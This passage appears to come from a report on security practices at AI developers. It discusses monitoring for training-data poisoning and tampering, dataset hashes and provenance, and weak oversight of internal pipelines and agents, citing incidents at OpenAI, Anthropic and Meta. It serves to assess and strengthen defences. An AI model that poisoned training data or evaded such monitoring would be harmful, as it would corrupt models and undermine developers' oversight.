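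Theft of training data is a smaller worry, since much of it is public, but monitoring is still needed to detect tampering. RAND offers no scale for this monitoring, developers disclose very little about it, and of the three sets of rules, only the European code mentions tampering with training data. Part of the reason is that nobody can reliably detect careful poisoning, so a company's failure to test for it isn't neglect. But hashes and provenance records for datasets are already practical, and it isn't publicly known how many developers use them. Research on detection appears underfunded for the size of the risk.

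The claim that monitoring is neglected is strongest for the rest of the pipeline, meaning the research networks, software servers, test environments and accounts that people and agents use daily. OpenAI monitored its public products more closely than its internal tests and didn't act on warnings for weeks. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to one company. OpenAI has since tightened its controls and watches its agents' reasoning and actions more closely, so the claim applies most clearly to the period before July 2026. Without independent tests, it is hard to know how much has improved.
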